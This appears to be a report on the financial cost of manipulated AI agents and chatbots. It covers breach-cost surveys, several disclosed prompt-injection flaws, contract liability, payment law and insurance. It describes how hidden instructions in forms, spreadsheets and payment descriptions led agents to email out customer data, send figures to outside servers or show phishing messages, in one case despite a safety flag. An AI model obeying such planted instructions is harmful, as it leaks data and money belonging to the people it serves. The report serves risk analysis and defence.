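The FBI's total for AI-related scams counts money that criminals took by deceiving people, for example by imitating a relative's voice with AI, so it doesn't measure what companies lose when someone manipulates their agents. Those attacks deceive the AI system instead of a person, and the company may have no reason to describe its loss as an AI scam.

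## What leaked data costs: disclosed flaws and breach surveys

Most of the cost of leaked data comes after the theft, from the work the company has to do and the customers it loses. The evidence comes from flaws that security researchers have found in real products and from IBM's yearly survey of companies that have had data breaches of any kind.

### How a leak becomes a bill

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the survey by interviewing people who dealt with a breach at their own organisation. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) divides the costs into four groups.

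| Group | What it includes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Investigators, audits, crisis management, briefing executives | $1.47 million |
| Lost business | Downtime, lost customers, damaged reputation | $1.38 million |
| Post-breach response | Help lines, credit monitoring, lawyers, discounts, fines | $1.20 million |
| Notification | Telling the people affected, dealing with regulators | $0.39 million |
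| Total | | $4.44 million |

Fines make up less of the cost of a breach than many people expect. About a third of the breaches led to a fine, and only a quarter of those fines exceeded $250,000. Detection, escalation and lost business made up $3.18 million of the $4.99 million average breach cost in the 2026 edition, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

The four groups leave out money stolen from the company and harm to the people whose records leaked. Some companies recover part of the cost from customers. In the 2025 edition, 45% of organisations said they had raised prices because of the breach.

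Slow discovery seems to make a breach more expensive. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives an average cost of $4.32 million for breaches contained within 200 days and $5.65 million for those that took longer. SecureWorld attributes almost all of this difference to speed. That goes too far, because complicated breaches probably take longer to contain and also cost more for other reasons. The pattern is still worrying for agents, which can leak data without their users noticing.

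### Flaws in four products

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build their own agents. Capsule Security, a startup that sells protection for agents, tested one by planting instructions in the comment field of a form it would read. The agent looked up customer data and emailed it to an outside address. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection* (2026) reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. It used an approved Outlook function, so leak-prevention software didn't react.

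Capsule found a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. An attacker fills in a public sales enquiry form, and the attack begins when an employee asks the agent to review the enquiry. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that a single form could extract customer records in bulk. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that his team never reached a limit on how much data the agent would send.

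Salesforce called the leak route "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires human approval. Paz replied that an agent whose every action needs approval isn't really an agent. When Capsule published both flaws in April 2026, it said Salesforce had not closed the email route, but CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) lists both as fixed. Capsule announced $7 million in funding the day it published the flaws, so it had a reason to make them sound alarming. But Microsoft had confirmed the Copilot Studio flaw and rated its severity 7.5 out of 10.

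The flaw in Ramp's spreadsheet agent exposed a company's own finances rather than its customers' details. *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, describes a test in which a user imports a table of industry statistics containing hidden instructions, then asks the agent to compare it with a confidential financial model. The agent sent figures from the financial model to an outside server without asking for approval. PromptArmor reported the flaw on February 19, 2026, and Ramp fixed it on March 16.

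A leak like this might not require the company to notify customers or provide credit monitoring. The damage would come from how a competitor or a buyer used the figures, and the company might never trace a lost contract to the spreadsheet.

PromptArmor had already found a nearly identical flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Excel. The tool did ask for approval, but this couldn't protect a company because the request didn't show employees the dangerous formula they were approving.

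A flaw in the AI assistant of bunq, a Dutch online bank, could have cost customers money directly. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) explain how their security company, Blue41, sent €0.02 to a customer account with instructions hidden in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant displayed a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again. The bank's guardrails missed the instructions because they resembled ordinary transaction data. Blue41 later confirmed that bunq's fix worked.

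Sending such a payment to 10,000 customers would cost an attacker €200. If one customer in 1,000 believed the message and lost €2,000, the victims would lose a total of €20,000, and the bank might have to decide whether to repay them. Payment Expert (2026) reports that bunq paid €10 million to victims of online fraud and scams in 2024. Those payments have no known connection to the flaw, but they show that a bank can bear losses from scams on its customers.

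### Whether anyone was harmed

The published accounts of these four flaws describe researchers' tests and report no harm to any customer. The evidence is firmest for Copilot Studio, because CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation of that flaw as "none" on January 24, 2026. CISA's assessment is part of the official record, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). It is unclear from the accounts of the other three flaws whether anyone looked for real victims.

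A thief who exploited these flaws might have left little trace. In the Agentforce test, the employee who triggered the leak saw no sign of it. The Copilot Studio flaw stayed open for 52 days after Capsule found it, and VentureBeat advises companies with affected agents to check their records for that period. If 1,000 companies each spent $3,000 on the check, the total would be $3 million, even if nobody had stolen anything.

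Incident databases can make the harm look more certain than it is. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI-written entry, classifies the Microsoft and Salesforce flaws as realised harm on the grounds that somebody had exploited them "in practice". The news reports describe no exploitation beyond Capsule's own testing.

Two breaches from 2026 involved AI but did not start with a manipulated agent. In April, the cloud company Vercel disclosed unauthorised access to its internal systems. *Vercel Customer Data Breach Highlights CX Risks of "Shadow AI" Tools* (Willing, 2026) links that breach to a third-party AI tool and compromised credentials. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes how, in February, an agent run by the security company CodeWall broke into Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, through an ordinary database flaw.

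IBM's breach survey provides better evidence that real breaches happen. In the 2025 edition, 13% of 600 organisations reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, and 17% of those, or about 13 organisations, reported prompt injection. IBM doesn't name them, and its figures don't separate agents from chatbots.

### Following one flaw through the bill

Suppose a distributor of kitchen appliances used a Copilot Studio agent to sort enquiries, and a thief used the flaw to copy the names, addresses and phone numbers of 20,000 customers before Microsoft fixed it. Capsule's test showed that such an agent could leak this kind of data, but the theft and most of the costs below are invented.

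| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen money | Known: the attack copies data and moves no money | $0 |
| Repairing the flaw | Known: Microsoft fixed it centrally, and customers had nothing to install | $0 |
| Investigation | Assumed: 300 hours at $400 | $120,000 |
| Notification | Assumed: 20,000 people at $2 each | $40,000 |
| Help line and identity protection | Assumed: 2,000 people at $50 each | $100,000 |
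| Downtime | Assumed: ten days of sorting enquiries by hand, at $2,000 a day | $20,000 |
| Fine | IBM's 32% chance of a fine, with an assumed size of $150,000 | $48,000 |
| Claims and lawyers | Assumed | $100,000 |
| Lost customers | Assumed: 2% leave, each worth $500 in profit | $200,000 |
| Total | | $628,000 |

The two items known from the disclosure are both zero, so the total depends on assumptions and a survey average. The assumption about lost customers matters most. If 10% left instead of 2%, the cost of losing them would rise to $1 million and the total to about $1.43 million. Fewer than 2% might leave, since many customers have probably had their phone numbers leaked before.

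A shortcut is to multiply the 20,000 records by $160, the average cost of a leaked customer record in the 2025 edition, which gives $3.2 million, a much higher estimate. IBM warns against applying this rate to breaches of millions of records, but 20,000 is well within the range it studied. The surveyed companies may be larger than the distributor, with more systems to search and more revenue to lose. The distributor's managers may also have forgotten costs that people who have been through a breach remember, such as months of staff time.

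### IBM's 2026 figures

The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average cost of a breach rose to a record $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). Baker Donelson gives the US average as $11.5 million and reports that the share of breaches involving AI systems rose from 13% to 21%.

The 21% applies only to organisations that had already suffered a breach. If 5% of all companies had a breach in a given year, about 1% would have had one involving their AI. Few of those breaches may have involved an agent that followed an attacker's instructions. IBM lists the most common causes as compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%).

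The 2025 edition also covered the consequences of these AI incidents. Among the organisations affected, 31% reported disrupted operations, 31% unauthorised access to sensitive data, 23% financial loss and 17% reputational damage. The gap between the last two is about five organisations, so it is only weak evidence that these attacks are mainly a financial problem. The 23% figure also seems low given that breaches targeting AI cost an average of $4.46 million. Respondents probably took "financial loss" to mean stolen money and didn't count the cost of investigators and lawyers.

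### Three different figures near $6 million

In its press release, IBM highlights an average cost of $6 million for breaches in which attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people with deepfakes or to produce malware. A company with no AI agents can still have such a breach, for example if an employee obeys a faked voice on the phone.

IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost at $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. IBM's researchers, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), argue that such attacks cost more because the company has to restore trust in how its model behaves as well as repair its systems.

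The average cost of a breach is $4.99 million for 2026, up from $4.44 million for 2025. Some press reports mix up the figures. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives $6 million as the average for all breaches and $4.99 million as the previous year's average.

The $5.89 million average for prompt injection breaches is the closest figure to the cost of a manipulated agent, but it is probably based on very few cases. If 17% of AI-related breaches involved prompt injection in 2026, as in 2025, the average would cover about 21 organisations. Twenty breaches costing $3.7 million each and one costing $50 million would produce almost the same average, even though none of them cost close to that amount.

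### How far the averages can be trusted

IBM acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. The 2025 edition states that margins of error cannot be calculated because Ponemon did not choose the organisations by scientific sampling. The sample probably leans towards companies with mature security programmes, and those that declined may have had quite different costs. The costs are interviewees' estimates, including a guess at the value of customers who left or never came. IBM also sells security products, and a high average helps promote them.

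Ponemon leaves out very small and very large breaches. Its 2026 range was 2,590 to 115,380 records, which excludes a breach as large as Equifax's. Leaving out the largest breaches keeps them from dominating the average, but a few unusually expensive cases can still pull it well above what a typical company pays. Leaving out small breaches, such as an agent emailing out one client's file, also raises the average.

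Averages for smaller groups are even less reliable. Security Management reports an average breach cost of $7.37 million for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, but according to IBM that figure is based on 34 organisations.

### What figure to use for an agent leak

A company like those in IBM's survey can reasonably plan for a cost of $5 million from a leak of several thousand to about 100,000 customer records, or $11.5 million if it is in the United States. Adding a premium because an agent caused the leak is hard to justify. In the survey's 2025 edition, breaches that targeted AI cost only $20,000 more than the overall average, and the larger difference in 2026 may come from a few cases.

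A small company should instead build its own estimate from the number of records its agent can reach, as in the distributor's table, and treat $5 million as a bad outcome. The choice makes a large difference to the budget. For the retailer with the refund agent, which expects to lose $20,000 a year to refund fraud and has a 2% yearly chance of a leak, the three figures give these results:

| Cost of a leak | Expected yearly loss, including refund fraud | Gordon–Loeb ceiling on security spending |
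|---|---|---|
| $628,000 | $32,600 | $12,000 |
| $5 million | $120,000 | $44,000 |
| $11.5 million | $250,000 | $92,000 |

The 2% chance is still an assumption in every row. IBM's survey can't provide a measured rate because it covers only companies that had a breach that year.

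## Who pays: contracts, payment rules, liability law and insurance

A company that loses money through a manipulated agent will try to recover some of it from the lab, a software vendor, the bank or an insurer, although the retailer budgeted as if it would pay for a leak alone. The furniture importer's loss is the easiest to follow because it is a single payment. Its agent read a doctored invoice and sent €18,000 to an attacker's account.

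Paying a thief does not normally settle a debt to someone else, so the importer has to pay the €18,000 again, this time to the real supplier, unless the supplier's own carelessness helped the thief. Suing the thief is worthwhile only if someone can find both the thief and the money.

### What labs and vendors agree to pay

Suppose the importer built its agent on an Anthropic model and paid Anthropic €2,400 over the past year. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* normally cap each side's liability at the fees for the previous 12 months, so the importer could recover at most €2,400, or 13% of its loss.

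The importer would probably recover nothing from Anthropic. Anthropic provides its models "as is", leaves customers to decide when a person should review the output, and accepts no liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, revenue or data. The importer could argue that stolen cash is a direct loss, but it would also have to show that Anthropic broke a promise, and Anthropic's terms include no promise that a model will resist prompt injection.

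The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement had the same 12-month limit, with an exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The January 2026 version keeps that exception, according to *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a page from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. The 2025 version also included a warranty that the services would match their documentation. A customer might have a claim if OpenAI had described a defence that didn't exist, but would struggle to win one over a real defence that sometimes fails.

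Labs promise to pay for some claims that outsiders bring against their customers. These promises, called indemnities, cover intellectual property at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google Cloud describes its indemnity for AI output in the same way, and Microsoft has a similar commitment on copyright. The lab might pay if a newspaper sued the importer over an article its agent had copied, but not if the importer's customers sued because the agent had sent them false payment requests.

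Anthropic's customers must also indemnify and defend it against outsiders' claims related to their "inputs", meaning anything they or their users submit to the service. Read literally, that includes the attacker's invoice, because the importer's own agent submitted it to the model. If one of the importer's customers paid a false request and sued Anthropic, the importer could have to pay Anthropic's legal bill as well as its own. An arbitrator might reject such a broad reading, but the importer would have to pay a lawyer to argue the point.

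OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, explicitly make users of its Dots agents responsible for the agents' actions and transactions. Users must also set suitable limits, monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to their bank or payment provider. Microsoft likewise makes customers responsible for how they design, develop and use any agent they build with its AI services. If a customer's records had leaked through the Copilot Studio flaw, the starting point would therefore have been a contract that made the customer responsible for its agent, even though the flaw was in Microsoft's own product.

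Some liability limits are much lower. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta products to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less, and provide no indemnity. OpenAI also excludes beta services from its indemnities. Labs often release new agent features as betas, so these terms apply when the labs have had the least experience of attacks on those features. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* also set a $1,000 limit for shops that supply it with product listings.

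If the importer had bought a finished invoice agent from a software vendor, its claim would be against the vendor. The vendor could try to recover the money from the lab, but the lab's liability limit would cap the amount. Vendors also have good reason not to guarantee the result. Mick McNeil, whose company Deliverance AI sells banks a system for controlling agents, says in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection.

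All of these are standard terms. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but a furniture importer spending €2,400 a year probably can't.

### When a payment counts as authorised

The importer should call its bank first, since the money may still be in the thief's account. If the money has gone, a refund depends on whether the importer authorised the payment.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The importer gave its agent access to the payment system, and the agent used that access in the agreed way. The importer was mistaken about who would receive the money, but the bank still had a valid order. The bank would therefore probably not have to refund the €18,000, although it may have to help trace the money. If a thief had stolen the importer's login and made the payment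 directly, the payment would have been unauthorised and the bank would normally have had to refund it.

A spending limit works better if the bank enforces it. If the importer only instructs its agent not to pay more than €10,000 at a time, an injection might override the instruction, and the bank would have no reason to refuse the €18,000 order. If the importer agrees the limit with the bank, the payment should fail. An attacker could still ask for two payments of €9,000, so the importer would also need a daily limit or a rule that a person approves new payees.

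Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the name on a transfer matches the account holder's name, and to warn the payer if it doesn't. This could stop a doctored invoice that combines the real supplier's name with the thief's account number. But if the agent receives the warning and proceeds anyway, the bank has met its obligation and the importer bears the loss. Businesses can also opt out of the check for payments sent in batches, which is how many companies pay invoices.

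US law usually leads to the same result for business transfers. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, the customer bears the loss if it authorised the order or is bound by it under the law of agency. Even if the order was unauthorised, the customer usually bears the loss when the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who had gained access through its own systems. That would be hard to prove after a prompt injection, because the order came from the customer's own agent. However, the rule was not written with AI agents in mind, and courts could disagree about whether an attacker who only sends an invoice has gained access to the customer's systems.

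Consumers have more protection, but it's unclear how it applies to agents. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from personal accounts in the US, defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by another person without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. It excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card or login to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. If someone gives an agent a bank login and a prompt injection makes it pay a thief, the bank could argue that the consumer gave the agent access. The consumer could reply that an agent isn't a "person" and had no authority to pay thieves. OpenAI sensibly tells users to report errors to their bank, but reporting them doesn't guarantee a refund.

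Credit card purchases are also subject to the card networks' dispute rules. If a cardholder reports a fraudulent online purchase, the card issuer can reverse the payment through a chargeback. The merchant usually bears the loss, but the issuer generally bears it if the buyer's identity was verified through a system such as 3-D Secure. A cardholder who authorized an agent to shop has a weak claim that somebody else used the card, but can still dispute a purchase if the goods never arrived or did not match their description.

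A cardholder would have a good case for disputing the fake $3 licence key that Zscaler found, because the key was worthless. But many people wouldn't bother to dispute $3, and the attackers asked for cryptocurrency, which has no chargebacks. The manipulated purchase of basketball shoes would be harder to dispute, because the shoes might match their description and the customer had signed for the purchase. Google's signed mandates could therefore help an honest merchant defeat a false fraud claim, but also help a dishonest one keep the proceeds of a manipulated ranking.

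An undeserved refund leaves the retailer worse off than a stolen card payment would, because its own agent sent the money. The retailer can ban the customer or sue, but few companies would sue over $400.

### Contracts made by electronic agents

A company whose agent agreed to a bad price can't argue under US law that software is unable to make a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can act without review by an individual. Two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or read the terms, and an agent can also form one with a person.

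The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it applies only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. This gives a company some room to argue that an attacker caused the action. But a company that chose the agent, connected it to its booking system and let it quote prices will find it hard to disown an ordinary quotation. A Canadian tribunal likewise held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot told a customer.

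General contract law still applies, and it gives the company two possible ways out of the deal. If the hotel were in the United States, it could try to cancel for misrepresentation because the guest invented a rival offer. It would have to prove the lie and show that it was reasonable to rely on it. Showing reasonable reliance might be hard for a hotel that had told its agent to match any offer without evidence.

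A company can also sometimes cancel a contract if it made a serious mistake about a basic assumption and the other side had reason to know. This helps most when the price is absurd, since someone who gets a car dealer's chatbot to offer a car for a dollar must know that something has gone wrong. Smaller discounts, which are harder for a company to notice, are also harder to undo, because a guest offered a room for €60 instead of €140 can plausibly say that it looked like a good discount.

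Under UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 rooms instead of 10, can cancel if the agent gave no chance to correct the error and the individual acts promptly. The rule doesn't let a company cancel because its own agent offered overly generous terms.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product must prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer cannot avoid this liability to the victim by contract, or reduce it because a hacker also contributed to the harm.

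These rules do little for a company that loses money, although they appear to make labs pay for weak defences. Only natural persons can claim, so the importer cannot. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a person whose agent sent their savings to a thief could not claim the missing money under the directive.

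If an injection made a household agent delete a family's photographs or turn off the heating until the pipes burst, the manufacturer might owe compensation for the lost data or property, with no 12-month cap. The directive therefore gives labs and software makers a stronger reason to prevent physical damage in homes than fraud in offices.

Leaked records mostly fall outside the directive as well, because a breach of privacy does not by itself count as damage. The insurance broker's clients would instead claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which allows compensation for financial loss or distress. Their most obvious target would be the broker, because it decided how to use their records. A lab that only processes data on the broker's instructions has narrower duties. It could be liable for breaching them, but a successful injection against its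 model isn't clear evidence of a breach.

### Exclusions that miss the stolen payment

Most insurance policies were written before agents existed and don't mention them. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC would benefit if companies decided they needed a separate policy for agents, but its report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, had co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and universities.

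Insurers are making their policies more explicit about AI. In January 2026, ISO, an organisation that drafts standard US policy forms, released three optional exclusions for commercial general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, according to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes about how far such wording reaches. These could occur if a company used AI for only one small step in a process that caused harm.

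*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports 2,369 records of these exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026. In the same article, Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, warned that insurers that file an exclusion haven't necessarily applied it.

The number matters less for manipulated agents than it first appears, because general liability insurance pays when a company injures other people or damages their property. Even before January, it would not have covered the importer's stolen €18,000, because that was the importer's own money. It does cover "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Rosanes mentions a solar installer that is suing Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false statements in its AI search summaries. For a company with ordinary liability insurance, the new exclusions would raise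 the cost of a chatbot saying something damaging more than the cost of an agent paying a false invoice.

Exclusions in professional liability policies could matter more to an agent's deployer. These policies cover mistakes in a company's services to clients, such as an insurance broker's AI agent sending out the wrong files. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes filings by major insurers for exclusions that would remove coverage for any claim resulting from the use of AI. A broker with such an exclusion would have to rely on its cyber insurance, which might not cover its clients' claims.

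### Whether cyber insurance covers an injection

Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify what they cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing and rewording their policies. QBE's head of cyber said that losses remain covered when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, and described AI as a "risk amplifier". A Beazley spokesperson said the company was developing new cover because customers want AI included in broad cyber policies. Ryan Kratz of MSIG said insurers would have to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself.

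It is still unclear whether an insurer would pay the importer. Many cyber policies cover losses from a security event, such as an intruder getting into a computer system. Here, the attacker sent an invoice to an address that accepts invoices, and the agent paid it with valid credentials. The importer could argue that hidden instructions had taken over its agent, and the insurer could respond that nobody had broken in. The same dispute is harder to resolve when nobody attacked the agent, because there is no outsider to blame.

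The importer might do better with insurance against crime or fraudulent transfers. Salangsang describes cyber policies that now cover losses from instructions sent through deepfakes. But these policies may not cover an agent manipulated by text in an invoice if their wording refers only to faked voice or video, or only to deceived employees. According to Rosanes, insurers and customers would probably argue over a deepfake theft like the one at the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred about $25 million, because the employee sent the money voluntarily. The dispute would be harder to resolve if an agent had sent the money, because nobody has decided whether software can act voluntarily.

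In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM described four AI-related losses that would involve different policies: payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an important AI provider. Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that their report does not identify which policy would pay for each loss. The theft from the importer is closest to the first case, although it needs no deepfake. The broker's leak fits the second. If the importer's agent also sent customers false payment requests, the customers' claims might fit the third, and the importer could have to ask two insurers to pay for one attack.

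The importer also has to prove what happened. S-RM's Joani Green warned that ordinary computer logs may not be enough, because investigators need to know what the agent read and which tools it used. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes the same problem for pricing insurance, because records are sparse and an agent may behave differently when investigators repeat the task. If the importer can't produce the invoice and a record of the agent's actions, an insurer could reasonably suspect an ordinary accounting error.

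Even a valid claim may pay less than expected. Salangsang describes a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for AI-related losses. That would cover the importer's €18,000 loss, if the loss exceeded the deductible, but would leave the company to bear most of a $5 million data leak. Some policies also exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers. This protects insurers from thousands of simultaneous claims, but leaves companies without cover when they would be least able to help each other.

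### How insurance could improve or weaken security

Companies can now buy insurance written specifically for AI. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL offer policies for problems such as false output and poor performance, according to Claims Journal. These policies don't necessarily cover theft through an agent. Kenneally says specialist policies are usually quite narrow and their limits can be low for the risk.

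AIUC combines insurance with audits and a safety standard called AIUC-1 to give companies a financial incentive to reduce risk (Fortune, 2025). A single company may have too few losses to learn from its own records which precautions work. In principle, an insurer can learn this from claims across many companies and charge less to those that take effective precautions. It might find, for instance, that requiring approval for new payees prevents more theft than buying a second filter.

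The example of the retailer with the refund agent shows how much the terms matter. Suppose the retailer has a 2% chance each year of a $5 million leak and insures only against that risk. It bears all of any uninsured loss, and each $30,000 it spends on security still halves the remaining risk.

| Insurance for the leak | Retailer's best security spending | Expected yearly loss left, including the insurer's share |
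|---|---|---|
| None | $44,000 | $43,000 |
| Pays up to $500,000, at a fixed premium | $40,000 | $47,000 |
| Pays the full $5 million, at a fixed premium | $0 | $120,000 |
| Pays the full $5 million, at a premium that falls as the risk falls | $44,000 | $43,000 |

Full cover at a fixed premium leaves the retailer with only the $20,000 of refund fraud to save, so it has no reason to spend anything on reducing the risk, a problem economists call moral hazard. The premium would have to be at least $100,000 to cover the insurer's average payout, and it would not fall if the retailer reduced the risk. If the insurer instead cut the premium by the full value of any improvement, the retailer would again spend $44,000. An insurer could get a similar result by requiring particular controls before covering the agent.

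The low limits that Salangsang criticises give companies a reason to keep spending on security. With only $500,000 of cover, the retailer still faces most of the cost of a leak, so it cuts its security spending by less than 10%. But low limits are a poor way to encourage caution, because a small company could go bankrupt after a leak that adequate insurance would have paid for.

Insurers don't yet know how much each precaution is worth. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard cyber control would have helped with 329 of them, or 92%. Her sample includes problems such as invented legal citations, so it can't show what share of prompt injections those controls would stop. Her finding does suggest that insurers should be careful about reusing their old questionnaires. Requiring a second password makes it harder to steal a staff account, but it doesn't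 protect an agent that is already logged in and reading a thief's invoice. Questions about payment limits, access to records and approval of new payees would be more useful.

### The party that pays and the party that can fix the model

The deployer has the strongest financial reason to prevent attacks, at least when the attacker steals the deployer's own money. Contracts leave it with most of the loss, payment rules usually treat the transfer as authorised, and an insurance claim may fail. When the attacker steals clients' data or uses the agent to defraud others, the deployer's share of the loss depends on who finds out and brings a claim, so it has less reason to prevent the harm.

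A company that deploys a closed model can't retrain it. The Frontier Model Forum assigns the work of making models resist prompt injection to model developers. Deployers are supposed to restrict access, isolate agents, monitor them and, where appropriate, keep records that investigators can use. Users should decide carefully what permissions to grant, and third parties such as merchants may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. This division is sensible, but it doesn't determine who should pay when one party does its part badly.

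Under the contracts, a lab is liable for little when a customer's payment is stolen. An insurer that pays the customer's claim can usually pursue whoever caused the loss, but it takes over the customer's rights along with their limits. If the importer could recover at most €2,400 from the lab, its insurer can recover no more than that.

Labs still have a commercial incentive to improve their models because customers can leave. Suppose each of the 1,000 retailers in the earlier example pays the lab $20,000 a year. If the $5 million improvement keeps 250 of them for one more year, the revenue would cover its cost. This incentive is weak when customers can't tell which model is safer, but insurers could strengthen it, even without suing anyone, by charging less to companies that use robust models.

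Legislators could make AI labs liable for more of the damage from manipulated agents. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. But labs might pass the cost on through higher fees, and if they bore every loss, companies that use agents would have less reason to limit what those agents can pay.

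## What reputational harm from public chatbots has cost

A chatbot that only produces text can still drive away a company's customers, lower its share price or lead to a fine. The size of the loss depends largely on whether the company is a deployer or a lab whose main product is the chatbot.

### Pranks on two deployers

Remoteli.io, a website that lists remote jobs, ran a Twitter bot on OpenAI's GPT-3 that replied to people about the benefits of remote work. In 2022 users discovered that they could tell it to ignore its instructions. According to Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot*, the bot claimed responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster and threatened to overthrow the US president if he didn't support remote work. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reports that hundreds of people joined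 in before the bot shut down.

Neither article gives a cost. The website lost a promotional tool and perhaps some goodwill, though the publicity may also have reached people who had never heard of the site.

A year later, pranksters found a ChatGPT-based chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. One got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Tahoe for $1 and to call the offer legally binding. A fully equipped Tahoe cost over $76,000, but the dealer did not honour the offer, according to Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot*. The dealer therefore lost no money on the deal.

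Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, did most of the work of responding. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that Fullpath's chief executive received an alert about unusual traffic, and his team switched off the chatbot on that dealer's site. He said that users had tried for hours, that most attempts failed, and that the chatbot never disclosed confidential information. If the response took 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it cost $2,000. Several hundred dealers used Fullpath's chatbots, and the company apparently left the others running, so it probably didn't see the prank as a serious danger to its business.

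Both cases fit Schulhoff's view that a company's chatbot can do little damage if it has no tools. Two cases can't establish a typical cost, but famous pranks are probably more embarrassing than most.

### The airline that had to pay

Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline money even though nobody had tricked the chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. According to another page on its site, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

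*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, concerned a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

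The flights would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02. The time Air Canada's employees spent on the dispute may well have cost the company more than that.

The decision has limited reach. Lerners, a law firm, notes that the tribunal hears only claims of up to C$5,000, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* says the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The decision also wouldn't help the buyer of the $1 Tahoe, because he told the chatbot to make the promise and could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on it.

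A plain chatbot can still cause a financial loss, and the loss grows if the chatbot repeats an error to many customers. If Air Canada's chatbot had given the same wrong answer to 5,000 passengers and each had won the same damages, the airline would have owed about C$3.25 million. An unprovoked error in a standard answer could therefore cost a company far more than a successful prank.

### Google's falls in market value

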